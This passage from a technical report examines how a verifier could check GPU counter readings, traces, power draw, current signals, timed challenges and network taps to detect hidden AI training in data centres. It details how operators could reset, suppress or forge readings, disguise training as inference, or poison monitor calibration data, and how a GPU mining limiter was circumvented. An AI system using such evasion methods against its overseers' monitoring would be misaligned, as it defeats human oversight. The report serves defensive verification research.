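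The verifier also needs a rule for counting this work. If a limit covers only the operations that update weights, the verifier has to separate them from generation, and counter readings can help with that. If the limit covers the whole process, some inference counts towards it, and the verifier needs records of the data to find out where the generated answers went.

### Large batch evaluation

Developers often run a model on thousands of test questions or documents at once. No customers are waiting, so the software can fill every batch and run the batches one after another. This steady repetition could look like a training loop, especially if the model only scores existing text, which requires forward passes but no decode.

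Kimpson and colleagues warn that this could cause false alarms. Their detector looks for the regular cycle of training in a data centre's power use, and they note that bulk evaluation, like a group of servers dedicated to prefill, may produce a similar cycle. The detector can show that the work repeats but not that the weights change. Gargiulo and Kulp's results are more encouraging, because they ran forward passes in a continuous loop and could still usually distinguish them from training. Again, their measurements were much faster than those DCGM provides.

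Honest customer traffic could also be mistaken for training. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they did not test inference servers with many users, whose requests arrive irregularly and vary in length. A classifier trained to associate inference with steady batches might misclassify this traffic, so the verifier should measure the classifier's false-positive rate on both steady and irregular inference.

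Evaluation is at least easy to check after an alarm, because the operator can keep the test questions, model version and outputs, and the verifier can rerun the evaluation and compare the results.

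## Who can alter a counter reading before the verifier sees it

A classifier or a comparison with a trace can be only as reliable as the readings it uses. A count starts in a register on the GPU and passes through several layers of software before it reaches the verifier. On current systems, an operator that owns its machines controls nearly all of those layers.

### From the register to the database

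NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes this path for Fleet Intelligence, the company's monitoring service for data-centre GPUs. Readings go from the GPU to the kernel driver, the part of the operating system that communicates with the chip. They then pass through two libraries, first NVML and then DCGM, to a monitoring program called an agent. An exporter then saves them to a file or sends them to a database elsewhere. Other monitoring systems have their own agents and exporters but rely on the same driver and libraries.

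The GPU's firmware, low-level software that runs on the chip, sits between the register and the driver. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, James Petrie and Onni Aarne cite a report that each NVIDIA GPU contains 10 to 40 small processors for internal tasks. Some of them power the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the kernel driver and has access to everything on the chip.

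The table follows a reading along this path on a machine that the operator owns. The last row is a PyTorch trace, for comparison.

| Stage | Who controls it | Existing protection | What altering a reading would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | NVIDIA, as the chip's designer | The circuit is fixed | A change to the chip |
| GPU firmware | NVIDIA | The GPU runs only firmware with NVIDIA's signature | NVIDIA's signing key, a security flaw or a physical attack |
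| Kernel driver | The operator | Signature checks that the machine's owner can configure | Administrator access and the skill to modify a driver |
| NVML and DCGM | The operator | None against an administrator | Administrator access and some programming |
| Agent and exporter | The operator | Encryption on the way to the database | Administrator access and some programming |
| Database | Whoever runs the server | Limits on who can edit records | Permission to edit records |
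| PyTorch trace | The operator | None | A text editor |

Tampering gets easier towards the end of the path. NVIDIA's *Usage* explains that the Fleet Intelligence agent can save its readings on the operator's machine as plain-text CSV or JSON files. If the operator supplies those files to the verifier, it can first edit the counter readings as easily as the trace. Counter readings are therefore harder to falsify than software logs only if they are protected, or the verifier collects them, early in the path.

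A count of tensor-active cycles starts on the chip, where an operator can't easily reach it, and NVIDIA could in principle protect it there. Much of a trace can't be protected this way, because tensor shapes and layer names come from software that the operator runs. They are only the operator's declaration, so the verifier needs something to test them against.

### When a tenant runs the driver

A cloud tenant's ability to alter a counter reading depends on how it rents the GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Manage Performance Counters Reference*, only administrators can use the counters by default, for security reasons. A tenant whose software runs in a container, an isolated workspace on the provider's operating system, normally has no control over the driver. It can't even read the counters unless the provider allows it, according to NVIDIA's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*.

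Many tenants instead rent a virtual machine with a whole GPU assigned to it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that in this arrangement only the driver inside the virtual machine has access to the GPU. The tenant usually administers the virtual machine, so it controls the driver, the libraries and any agent the provider asks it to install. The provider can no longer assume that the trace and the counter readings come from different parties.

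Most servers have a second route to the GPU through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard with its own network connection, which technicians use to manage the server remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur list performance counters among the information it can reach, but don't specify which ones. A provider could use it to get readings without going through the tenant's driver. It is less useful against an operator that owns the server, because that operator controls the management controller too.

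### Three claims behind one number

A verifier that accepts a tensor activity of 0.4 relies on three separate claims:

1. The GPU counted the right events.
2. The GPU was running genuine firmware.
3. The number that arrived is the number the GPU counted.

The verifier can test the first claim by running known workloads on its own machines. Wang and colleagues' nearly exact counts on an H20 are good evidence for that claim.

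An operator can't simply write firmware that reports half the real tensor activity, because an NVIDIA GPU won't run firmware without NVIDIA's signature. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how the GPU checks the firmware at startup using a key built into the chip. The hardware then prevents changes to the firmware until the next reset. Petrie and Aarne add that devices with rollback protection also reject older versions, which might contain known flaws.

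The third claim needs its own evidence, because the firmware cannot control a number after passing it to the driver. A sealed electricity meter has the same weakness if the customer reads it and phones in the result, since the bill can be wrong even when the meter is accurate.

Bugs can also change a reading. The release notes for NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* list fixed bugs including a page that showed zeros for all NVLink error rates, duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs, and a chart that had no data for machines with newer agents. None of these bugs affected the counting on the chip, but anyone relying on the display would have had the wrong information.

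Monfared and colleagues' statement that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress the counters may seem to conflict with NVIDIA's account of signed firmware. Monfared and colleagues give no experiment or citation for it, but NVIDIA's own documentation supports most of it:

- **Reset.** According to NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, the GPU's energy total covers only the time since the driver was last reloaded, and an administrator can reload the driver.
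- **Suppress.** An administrator can pause DCGM or stop the agent with an ordinary command.
- **Forge.** An administrator who controls the driver or the software after it can change the number on its way to the verifier. Writing a false value into the register itself would be much harder, and Monfared and colleagues don't demonstrate it.

A host can reset, suppress, or forge the reported values without modifying the firmware. A reset makes a running total fall and suppression leaves a gap, so the verifier can see both and ask for an explanation. A well-forged reading looks like any other, so the verifier can detect it only by comparing it with other data.

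### What a GPU attests

A GPU can use attestation to prove which firmware it is running. The verifier sends the GPU a nonce, a random number used only once, so that the operator can't reuse an old report. The GPU returns a report containing the nonce and measurements of its firmware and settings, signed with the chip's own private key. NVIDIA's attestation service checks the signature and compares the measurements with the expected values.

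NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything the service can confirm, including the GPU's model and identity number, its firmware and driver versions, whether secure boot and debugging features are on, and whether the measurements match. None of its three published versions includes a counter reading.

The list includes a check of "driver" measurements, which is easy to misunderstand. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that attestation still passed after they loaded a modified kernel driver. A reply explains that the measurements cover the part of the GPU's firmware that the driver loads when it starts. The driver itself runs on the CPU, and "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly". A successful attestation is therefore good evidence about the first two stages of the path but very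 little evidence about the third.

The attestation report passes through the same driver on the GPU's server, according to Intel (2026), whose Trust Authority service checks NVIDIA GPUs. A malicious driver could withhold the report but could not change it without invalidating the signature. A signed counter reading would have the same protection, but NVIDIA doesn't appear to offer one.

The verifier can extend the check to the driver by also using the CPU. Recent Intel and AMD processors can run a confidential virtual machine, which keeps its memory hidden from the rest of the computer and can attest to the software it started with. If that software includes the GPU driver and a monitoring program, the verifier can compare both with approved versions. Intel recommends attesting the CPU and GPU together and considers GPU attestation alone incomplete.

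### Confidential computing turns the counters off

To use a GPU with a confidential virtual machine, the operator switches the GPU to a confidential computing mode, which NVIDIA introduced with Hopper, the H100's generation. In this mode the GPU encrypts the data it exchanges with the CPU. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, each side also counts the messages in a sequence and uses the count in the encryption, so a replayed message no longer decrypts correctly.

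This mode could protect readings between the GPU and an approved monitor, but the monitor would have almost nothing to read. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the full confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters because an attacker could use them to infer what a customer's program is doing. The GPU also limits the management controller to basic information about the card's health, which closes the second route.

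They refer in their explanation to the counters behind NVIDIA's developer tools and don't mention DCGM or GPM. DCGM's profiling fields use the same counter hardware, so they are probably unavailable too. A verifier could settle this by switching a GPU to confidential mode and requesting tensor activity.

NVIDIA also provides a developer version of the mode in which the counters work. But NVIDIA's release notes for Hopper state that a GPU started this way will fail attestation. The current options each lack something the verifier needs:

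| GPU and mode | Firmware check | Driver check | Profiling counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, ordinary mode | Not through Fleet Intelligence | Not through GPU attestation | Available |
| Blackwell, ordinary mode | Through Fleet Intelligence | Not through GPU attestation | Available |
| Full confidential mode | Yes | Possible through the CPU | Disabled |
| Confidential developer mode | Attestation fails | Possible through the CPU | Available |

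An honest operator may have good reasons to use the full confidential mode. For example, a hospital might insist on it before sending patient records to a cloud service. The verifier would then have no profiling readings for as long as the service runs, which could be months. The parties to an agreement would have to set aside some GPUs for confidential work and check them another way, or persuade NVIDIA to let approved monitors read a few counters in this mode.

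Confidential computing also addresses a different conflict from the verifier's, since it protects a customer from the company that owns the machine. Under an agreement on AI training, the same operator might control both the machine and the virtual machine, and the verifier is the outsider who needs protection from false information.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects and protects

Fleet Intelligence already collects most of the readings a cross-check would use. *Data Collection Rationale* lists SM activity, occupancy, tensor activity, DRAM activity, clock speeds, power, energy, and the bytes sent and received over PCIe and NVLink. It also lists separate tensor fields for different number formats.

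The service protects its integrity checks and its telemetry very differently. NVIDIA says the integrity checks run daily or on request. In each check, the GPU signs measurements of its firmware, and NVIDIA's attestation service verifies them. These checks work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. The agent collects the telemetry, which includes the counter readings, through DCGM and sends it to NVIDIA without a signature from the GPU.

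The agent sends telemetry to NVIDIA over an encrypted connection and identifies itself with a digital token. This prevents outsiders from changing the readings in transit. However, the token is stored on the operator's machine, so it identifies the sender but doesn't show that the readings are true. An administrator can also stop the agent, unenroll the machine or choose which components to monitor.

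NVIDIA has published the agent's source code, so anyone can check what the official version collects. A verifier would still need evidence that the operator is running that version. Since version 1.5, customers have also been able to request an inventory report digitally signed by NVIDIA. The signature shows that the report came from NVIDIA's service and that nobody has changed it since. It would not reveal whether a reading was already false when it reached the service.

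These choices are reasonable for a service whose customers want to find faulty or idle GPUs and have no reason to deceive themselves. NVIDIA describes the service as optional. It would still help a verifier, because NVIDIA runs the database and the operator can't quietly edit last month's readings after seeing what the verifier asks about. Each agent also sends a regular signal that it is running, which makes gaps easier to notice. A GPU signature on the readings would protect the rest of the path.

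### Requirements for trustworthy readings

Rahman and Tajdari set out three requirements for a monitoring system that an operator can't deceive through software. They wrote these requirements for their classifier, but comparing counter readings with a trace needs much the same protection.

The monitor has to read the counters through a path the operator can't tamper with, such as verified firmware on the GPU. Otherwise, an administrator could return false values before any later protection applies.

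The system also has to sign the readings with a key held in hardware. With signatures alone, an operator could still record readings during a day of genuine inference and resubmit them while training a model. Rahman and Tajdari therefore tie each set of readings to a fresh nonce from the verifier, as attestation does. They also call for rate limits, which would make it harder to stockpile signed readings for later use.

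The last requirement is secure boot for the monitoring software, with attestation of everything that affects its output. Without these, an operator could replace the classifier with one that labels all work as inference. The requirement matters less if the GPU signs the readings and the verifier analyses them on its own computers, because a compromised monitor could then only withhold readings.

For 10,000 GPUs each producing one reading per second, signing every reading separately would take 864 million signatures a day. Each GPU could instead sign a hash of an hourly list of its readings, which would take 240,000 signatures a day and still let the verifier detect a change to any reading.

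If each GPU also signed its running total of tensor-active cycles once a day, the verifier could use that total to cover gaps in the readings. A restart would reset the total to zero, so the GPU would also have to sign a count of its restarts. That count would have to survive a restart, and the operator must not be able to lower it.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar design for measuring the computation in a training run. Meters on the chip, ideally inside a protected area, would record clock cycles or other signs of activity. The chip would create its own key pair, and the verifier would receive the public key before any measurements began. The chip would sign its measurements with the private key so the verifier could confirm which chip they came from. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that management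 software such as DCGM could securely enforce limits on how chips connect to each other, because tampering with it might require few resources, and the same concern applies to DCGM's counter readings.

They also point out that an operator could report selectively, so the verifier needs to know which chips took part in a run. An operator with 10,000 H100s could submit genuine signed readings for 9,900 of them, all matching the trace, while the other 100 trained a prohibited model. Signed telemetry therefore needs an accurate chip registry, which inspectors would have to check in person.

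### Where the protection could go

Petrie and Aarne propose a Guarantee Processor, a small computer attached to an AI chip that monitors the chip's use and checks it against agreed rules. A Secure Enclosure would protect the processor and the chip from physical tampering. They list performance counters among the possible data sources, along with memory contents, instructions, network traffic and power use. How far the verifier could trust a source would depend on whether it was measured inside the enclosure and which other components the measurement relied on.

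They compare four ways to add such a system:

| Approach | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| New hardware in the chip or on its circuit board | Best security and access to data | Would take roughly 4 to 8 years to replace the chips now used for frontier AI |
| Extra hardware added to existing machines | Faster, with less help from the manufacturer | Easier to disconnect or deceive |
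| New firmware | Uses processors already on the chip | Needs the manufacturer's signature and is hard for outsiders to audit |
| Software on an attested CPU | Fastest to deploy | The operator can run other software instead |

New firmware looks like the most promising way to protect counter readings. The GPU already has a signing key for attestation, and its internal processors have access to the chip's state. NVIDIA might be able to update existing GPUs to include signed running totals in the attestation report. The signature would protect the totals at every later stage on the way to the verifier, although the operator could still refuse to deliver them.

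Added hardware would depend less on NVIDIA. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the management controller, which in some newer servers is a plug-in module that is simple to swap. The controller can already read information such as power use, but it isn't on the main route for data entering and leaving the GPU, so an operator might more easily feed it false readings.

They see more promise in the network interface controller, which handles the GPU's communication with other servers. In their strongest design, all data entering or leaving the GPU would pass through the Guarantee Processor, so it would not have to depend on the GPU's reports of its own work. This design uses different evidence, which avoids the problem of protecting counter readings.

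### Trusting the manufacturer

If NVIDIA signs the firmware and the firmware signs the readings, the verifier has to trust NVIDIA. A signature shows that NVIDIA approved the firmware but doesn't rule out mistakes or hidden functions. In an agreement between states, one side might worry that the US government could order NVIDIA to sign firmware that under-reports activity on certain chips, and the other that the firmware could spy on its data centres. NVIDIA denies that its GPUs have backdoors, kill switches or tracking technology, but a government is unlikely to rely on that statement alone.

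Outsiders can't easily check NVIDIA's confidential mode themselves. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the mode's ease of use with the complexity of the proprietary systems underneath. Other companies' attestation services also depend on NVIDIA. Intel's service, for example, can check GPU evidence with its own local component instead of sending it to NVIDIA's attestation service, but the component still gets its reference values from NVIDIA.

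Both sides could test randomly chosen GPUs with known workloads, which would reveal firmware that always under-reports but not firmware that behaves normally until it receives a secret signal. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the Guarantee Processor's design so that each side can compare it with scans of randomly selected chips. The two sides could also install processors from several manufacturers and accept the majority result. Neither approach would be practical for a whole GPU, which is one reason to do the checking on a much smaller chip.

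Researchers have also defeated several kinds of trusted hardware, and NVIDIA says its confidential mode does not protect against sophisticated physical attacks. A verifier whose adversary is a state would therefore need seals, cameras or inspections as well as signatures.

### Privacy

Rahman and Tajdari describe their nine signals as privacy-preserving because they contain no weights, training data or code. That is fair for power, temperature and utilization readings taken once a second. More detailed counters can reveal more, which is why NVIDIA disables them in confidential mode and why Wave can estimate a model's dimensions from them. DCGM's averages fall in between. They would not normally reveal a layer's size, but they could show a competitor how busy a service is or when a company started a large training run.

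The monitoring software may also collect information the verifier doesn't need. The Fleet Intelligence agent records each machine's host name, its public and private network addresses, and the serial numbers of its GPUs and disks. A verifier needs to identify each GPU reliably but has little use for disk serial numbers. O'Gara and colleagues warn that hardware monitoring could help governments expand surveillance unless its designers limit who can see the data and how they may use it.

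One solution is to compare the trace with the readings inside the data centre and send out only a signed result. Petrie and Aarne's Guarantee Processor would work this way, so the operator would not have to reveal its model's details. But a failed check would give the verifier very little to investigate. Honest operators will sometimes fail, so the rules would have to specify in advance which readings and parts of the trace an operator must disclose after a failure.

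### NVIDIA's mining limiter

NVIDIA has already sold GPUs that detected a particular kind of work and responded to it. In February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find them, NVIDIA launched the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that recognised the calculations used to mine Ethereum and cut the card's mining speed by about half. The driver, the firmware and the chip checked one another, which was supposed to prevent owners from removing the limiter. NVIDIA later added limiters to other cards.

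The limiter first failed in March 2021, when NVIDIA accidentally released a developer driver that disabled it on the RTX 3060. Miners could keep using that version even after NVIDIA withdrew it. Independent programmers then found ways to recover part of the lost mining speed on later cards, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that it said restored full speed on most of them.

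This shows that a manufacturer can build workload detection into a mass-market chip and sell it to people who would rather not have it. It also shows that a single mistake by the manufacturer in a signed release can undo the protection without anyone breaking the signature. A monitoring system for AI would need to block withdrawn versions, for example with rollback protection, and the verifier would have to check which driver and firmware each machine was running.

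Training is harder to recognize than Ethereum mining because it comes in many forms and shares most of its arithmetic with inference, while mining repeats one known calculation with a distinctive pattern of memory use. But miners could see at once whether a workaround succeeded, because their mining speed went up. A GPU that only signs its counts and leaves the analysis to the verifier would give an operator no such feedback. The operator could still try workarounds against its own copy of the verifier's test, so the verifier has a reason to keep some details of the test secret, such as which hours it will examine.

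## Independent measurements that test the counter record

An operator who controls the driver can change the counter readings that a verifier sees, but not the electricity that the GPU used. Busy tensor cores draw much more power than idle ones. A verifier can therefore calculate how much power the reported activity would draw and compare that with the reading from its own power meter.

### From counter readings to watts

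Karfakis and colleagues calculate a GPU's energy use from its activity:

*E = N₁e₁ + N₂e₂ + … + PT*

Each *N* is a number of operations or bytes, and the matching *e* is the energy that one of them takes. *P* is the power the GPU draws when idle and *T* is the length of the period. For an A100 at 1,410 MHz, they use these published costs, in picojoules:

| Activity | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation on the tensor cores | 0.70 |
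| The same operation on padding | 0.37 |
| One 16-bit operation on the SM's ordinary units | 12.97 |
| One byte to or from main memory | 104.88 |
| One byte to or from the L2 cache | 37.68 |
| One byte sent to another GPU | 64 |

At their peak of 312 trillion operations per second, an A100's tensor cores would draw about 218 watts. The main memory, at its peak of 2.04 TB per second, would draw about 214 watts. If the readings showed a tensor activity of 0.2 when the true value was 0.7, the tensor cores would draw about 109 watts more than the readings implied. That difference is more than a quarter of the A100's 400-watt limit and easy to measure.

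A tensor activity of 0.3 and a DRAM activity of 0.3 draw almost the same power, so false counter readings could match the power meter if they showed memory traffic in place of tensor activity. But they would also have to match the trace, whose kernels imply particular amounts of arithmetic and memory traffic.

DCGM's main profiling fields also leave out L2 traffic, so the verifier would have to estimate it from the trace or calibrate the formula on known workloads. The fields are still useful for predicting power use. *A Practical Two-Stage Framework for GPU Resource and Power Prediction* (2026) used job logs and DCGM readings to predict the power use of VASP, a materials-simulation program, with up to 92 percent accuracy.

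### Calibration

Karfakis and colleagues' energy predictions were off by an average of 3.4 percent for inference and 4.4 percent for training on a single A100. On two to eight A100s, the errors were 6.8 percent for inference and 3.0 percent for training. This is good evidence that activity determines energy closely enough for a useful check. But the predictions used workload descriptions, not counter readings, and the measured energy came from NVML. The single-GPU runs also used a fixed clock of 1,065 MHz, which a data centre would rarely do.

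The energy for one operation can vary a lot. Kimpson and colleagues, who studied using power draw to detect hidden computation, multiplied matrices on an A100 in five number formats and six kinds of data. The format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5 and the data by a factor of 1.88. Multiplying zeros takes less energy because fewer transistors switch. The team could not control the clock speed, but estimates that the accompanying voltage changes add a factor of about 1.5.

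DCGM has fields for the clock and some number formats, but no counter describes the data being processed. The verifier could rerun a sample of the declared work with the same inputs and measure its energy use. Kimpson and colleagues found that energy use differed by only 2 to 3 percent among A100s of the same type, so a measurement on one should apply fairly well to another.

They also calculated how much hidden work a power meter could miss if the verifier had no counters at all. They express the answer as a share of what the GPU could do in the same period using the declared number format:

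| What the verifier knows | Hidden work it can't rule out |
|---|---|
| Total energy, the declared work and its number format | 1.16 |
| The above, plus the clock speed and the energy cost of a rerun | 0.34 |
| The above, if hidden work costs as much as a real model layer and the GPU never idles cold | 0.059 |

The highest value exceeds 1 because hidden work in 8-bit integers could run at twice the declared rate. These values are upper limits. In an experiment, the researchers hid work amounting to 0.41 by running the declared work on data that took less energy to process and using the saved energy for other computation. Reruns help very little unless the verifier knows the clock speed, and the operator could falsify that reading too. Kimpson and colleagues suggest measuring the clock speed with an antenna beside the rack, but they haven't tried this.

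### Matching the meter to the readings

The meter and the counter record need synchronised clocks. If a GPU's power jumps from 300 to 700 watts and the two clocks differ by 100 milliseconds, the one-second averages around the jump will disagree by about 40 watts. In an hour-long average, this error nearly disappears.

The verifier also has to know what the meter covers. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) describes power sensors outside the processors of two supercomputer systems. In tests during development, they were accurate to within 5 percent on one system and 1 percent on the other. They always read higher than the on-chip sensors because they sit before the last voltage regulators and include the regulators' losses. On the more accurate system, two of the four processors in each server share power lines with network cards, which adds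 about 30 watts to those processors' readings. A verifier can measure a constant offset like this and subtract it.

According to the same study, the external power readings are consistent enough to check the on-chip ones. But this check compares only power readings, so it would not reveal a falsified tensor reading. Rahman and Tajdari also expect power measurements at the wall or rack to strengthen monitoring, because an operator would have to deceive every layer of monitoring at once. No published study seems to have falsified tensor or DRAM readings and then tested whether a power meter exposed them.

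### Gargiulo and Kulp's current traces

Average power gives little information about the order of work within a second. Gargiulo and Kulp captured much faster changes by recording electric current on an H200. They used a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that clamps around the power cables, and collected 930 five-second traces at 10 million samples per second. The traces covered language models and 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting and copying memory.

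The classifier uses 30 statistics, most of which describe how the signal is distributed across frequencies. It was 97 percent accurate on models that were not in its training data. The phases of training differ most clearly below 200 Hz, and the optimizer update appears as a brief dip in the current.

The researchers also recorded 680 traces of training disguised in four ways: splitting up the optimizer update, slowing the training down, mixing it with decoy inference, and mixing LoRA training with decoy inference. They tested each disguise on a classifier that had learned from the other three. These classifiers detected at least 99 percent of the training under every disguise except the mixture of LoRA and inference. Learning from other disguises helped considerably, as a classifier that had seen no disguised work detected only 74 to 92 percent of the slowed-down training.

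Every training trace included at least one complete optimizer update, which made the task easier. A large run might process data for longer than five seconds between updates, so some windows would contain no dip. The verifier would need longer windows for such runs.

The coil doesn't register changes slower than about 34 Hz, so it can't measure average power or replace the meter in the energy check. A verifier could instead use it to test the timing in a trace. If the trace lists only inference but the current dips every second, as it would with optimizer updates, the verifier has reason to doubt both the trace and any counter readings that agree with it. Gargiulo and Kulp did not compare their recordings with kernel traces.

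### Testing a declaration

Kimpson tested whether a signal looks like the work the operator declared, rather than using a classifier to detect training. He trained his monitor only on recordings of permitted work (prefill, decode and idle time on an H200), so it needed no examples of training workloads or of the ways an operator might hide them.

The monitor uses an isolation forest, which scores a five-second window as more unusual when fewer random divisions of the data are needed to separate it from the rest. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5 percent of windows in separate recordings of declared work would exceed it. An alarm starts when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

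The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of training windows under each of five disguises. On a test day, it also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for all but about half an hour. That half hour was decode and produced no alarms, but it is too short to rule out six alarms an hour. The test day included no declared prefill, the kind of inference most like training.

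Kimpson's tests of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers show why the difference between the two questions matters. On his recordings, the classifier that had learned from disguised training labelled all of the declared prefill as training. The classifier that had learned without disguised examples mislabelled only 2.4 percent of the prefill, but it completely missed one of the hidden training runs. Kimpson's own monitor flagged 1 of 170 prefill windows, but it had learned from those same windows.

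An alarm from his monitor means only that the work was undeclared. Non-AI programs kept it in alarm 99.8 percent of the time, and a harmless job that the operator forgot to list would also set it off. Such an alarm is useful to a verifier checking a trace, because the trace is supposed to list everything. The verifier would still have to investigate whether the undeclared work was training.

### Bad recordings of declared work

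The monitor depends on recordings made on the operator's own GPU. Omitting one kind of declared work usually causes obvious false alarms, but Kimpson also found mistakes that produce no warning. In one case, the monitor was trained only on decode, but the recordings used to set the threshold included idle time. The unfamiliar idle windows pushed the threshold so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work.

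Even a small amount of training in the recordings can cause the same kind of failure. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the threshold was enough to hide one training run completely. Full fine-tuning went undetected when training made up 7 percent of the recordings the monitor learned from.

The verifier can test a monitor that raises no alarms by running known training. This test would have exposed the monitor that failed because of idle time, which flagged only 0.17 percent of ordinary training. But the monitor with 18 training windows in its threshold recordings would have passed, because it flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training even though it missed the training run mixed with inference. The test therefore has to include training that resembles the declared work as closely as hidden training might.

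Inspectors also need to watch the recordings being made and repeat them on several days. In a small check, monitors based on a few minutes of decode from one day flagged 29 percent of decode from other days. Kimpson's experiments used one 168-million-parameter model, and a service with many models and varied traffic would need many more recordings.

### Timed challenges

Monfared and colleagues propose a test that needs neither a sensor nor a trusted counter. The verifier sends the GPU a problem at an unpredictable time, then checks the answer and how long it took. If other work is using the same part of the chip, the answer takes longer. They tested four kinds of problem:

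| Problem | What it tests | GPU tested |
|---|---|---|
| Search for an input whose hash meets a condition | Ordinary arithmetic units and memory | T4 |
| Repeat a calculation in which each step needs the previous result | Ordinary arithmetic units | T4 |
| Multiply large matrices until a result meets a condition | Tensor cores | H100 |
| Compute a hash from data stored in the GPU's memory | Whether the data is still there | H100 |

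The matrix problem comes closest to checking tensor activity. It uses matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, so each product takes about 7 × 10¹³ operations, or at least 71 milliseconds on an H100. The verifier can check a product with little computation by multiplying it by a few random vectors. Running a language model on the same GPU slowed the answers, and larger models slowed them more.

A verifier could compare these results with the counter record, though Monfared and colleagues did not. If the counters showed an idle GPU but the answers came as slowly as from a busy one, the readings would be suspect. Working on the problem should also raise the counter readings, since one such product would add about 0.07 to tensor activity over a second at full clock speed. If the readings didn't rise, they might be invented or copied from another day.

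Solving times for this problem follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. The average solving time over 100 answers therefore has a standard error of about 10 percent, and a 20 percent slowdown would be only twice that error.

The memory test gives a clearer result. The verifier fills 60 GB of the H100's memory with random data, which the operator can't compress, and asks for a hash of it at a random time. When the data was in the computer's main memory instead, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. A prompt answer is therefore evidence that no other program was using that 60 GB. The test would leave 20 GB of an 80 GB H100 for everything else. The earlier 8-billion-parameter model needs about 33 GB to serve 64 requests with 2,000 tokens of context each, so the test would suit GPUs declared idle better than GPUs serving customers.

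A verifier can't tell from any of these problems what other work the GPU is doing. Declared inference could slow an answer, and hidden training could pause while the GPU answers. Another GPU of the same model could also answer in its place, which Monfared and colleagues accept in their design. A verifier could make this substitution harder by challenging every GPU in the facility at once. Monfared and colleagues report no false-positive or false-negative rates and don't present the tests as proof that a GPU ran a particular computation.

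### Network taps

Power and timing measurements do little to verify the reported traffic between GPUs, but a tap on a network cable can count the bytes independently. Suppose two eight-GPU servers each train a copy of the 8-billion-parameter model and combine their 16-bit gradients after every step. By the earlier all-reduce formula, each server sends 16 GB per step. If the PCIe counters showed much less, a tap between the servers would show that they were wrong.

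Heavy network traffic alone isn't evidence of training. If an operator runs prefill and decode on separate servers, the prefill servers send the KV cache to the decode servers over the network. At its peak rate, one H100 could process about 62,000 tokens and produce about 8 GB of cache per second with this model. Cache traffic flows mainly one way, while gradients flow both ways, so the verifier should compare traffic in both directions with the trace.

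A network tap can't measure NVLink traffic within a server, so it would miss training that used only the GPUs in one server. The device proposed by Cankaya and colleagues would also miss traffic between servers, because it covers only data entering and leaving the data centre. They leave taps on internal links to later work. Their device would mainly make it harder to move a secretly trained model out of the data centre. But they estimate that an operator with 200,000 GPUs might still hide 40 megabits per second of data in model replies, enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days.

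### Cost, privacy and scale

| Method | Main cost | What it could reveal | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter checked against on-chip power readings | A meter for each server | How busy the hardware is | AMD processors in two supercomputer systems |
| Current probe | A coil and recorder for each GPU | Possibly the model's structure | One H200 in each of two studies |
| Timed challenges | GPU time or memory | Little about the workload | T4 and H100 |
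| Network tap at the boundary | Engineering and data storage | Only hashes, until an audit | No hardware yet |
| Power meter for a whole facility | One meter | When large training runs take place | Simulated data |

A funding proposal on Manifund lists a Rogowski coil at $150, so one for each of 10,000 GPUs would cost $1.5 million before recorders and installation. Storing the signal could be a bigger problem. At 10 million two-byte samples per second per GPU, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 17 petabytes a day. Sampling at 38,000 per second, a rate at which Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier was still 95 percent accurate, would reduce this to about 66 terabytes.

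Slower sampling would probably help privacy too. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that used physical signals from chips to recover the structure of neural networks and even their weights. An operator might accept a probe more readily if the verifier analysed the signal on site and kept only the result. With Cankaya and colleagues' device, the verifier sees only hashes, so less is exposed.

A meter for a whole facility would be far cheaper than a probe on every GPU. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a meter taking two readings per second detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in five-minute windows, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The best disguise varied the amount of work in each training step and hid the training in up to 73 percent of windows. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way. In small training experiments,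 this disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result.

These simulations assumed that one large run used most of the facility's power. A facility-level meter would be much less useful for finding false readings from a few GPUs. If 100 of 10,000 H100s reported no activity while each drew its full 700 watts, the extra 70 kilowatts would be about 1 percent of what all 10,000 draw at full power. A 5 percent calibration error would hide that difference, but a meter on each server would show it immediately.
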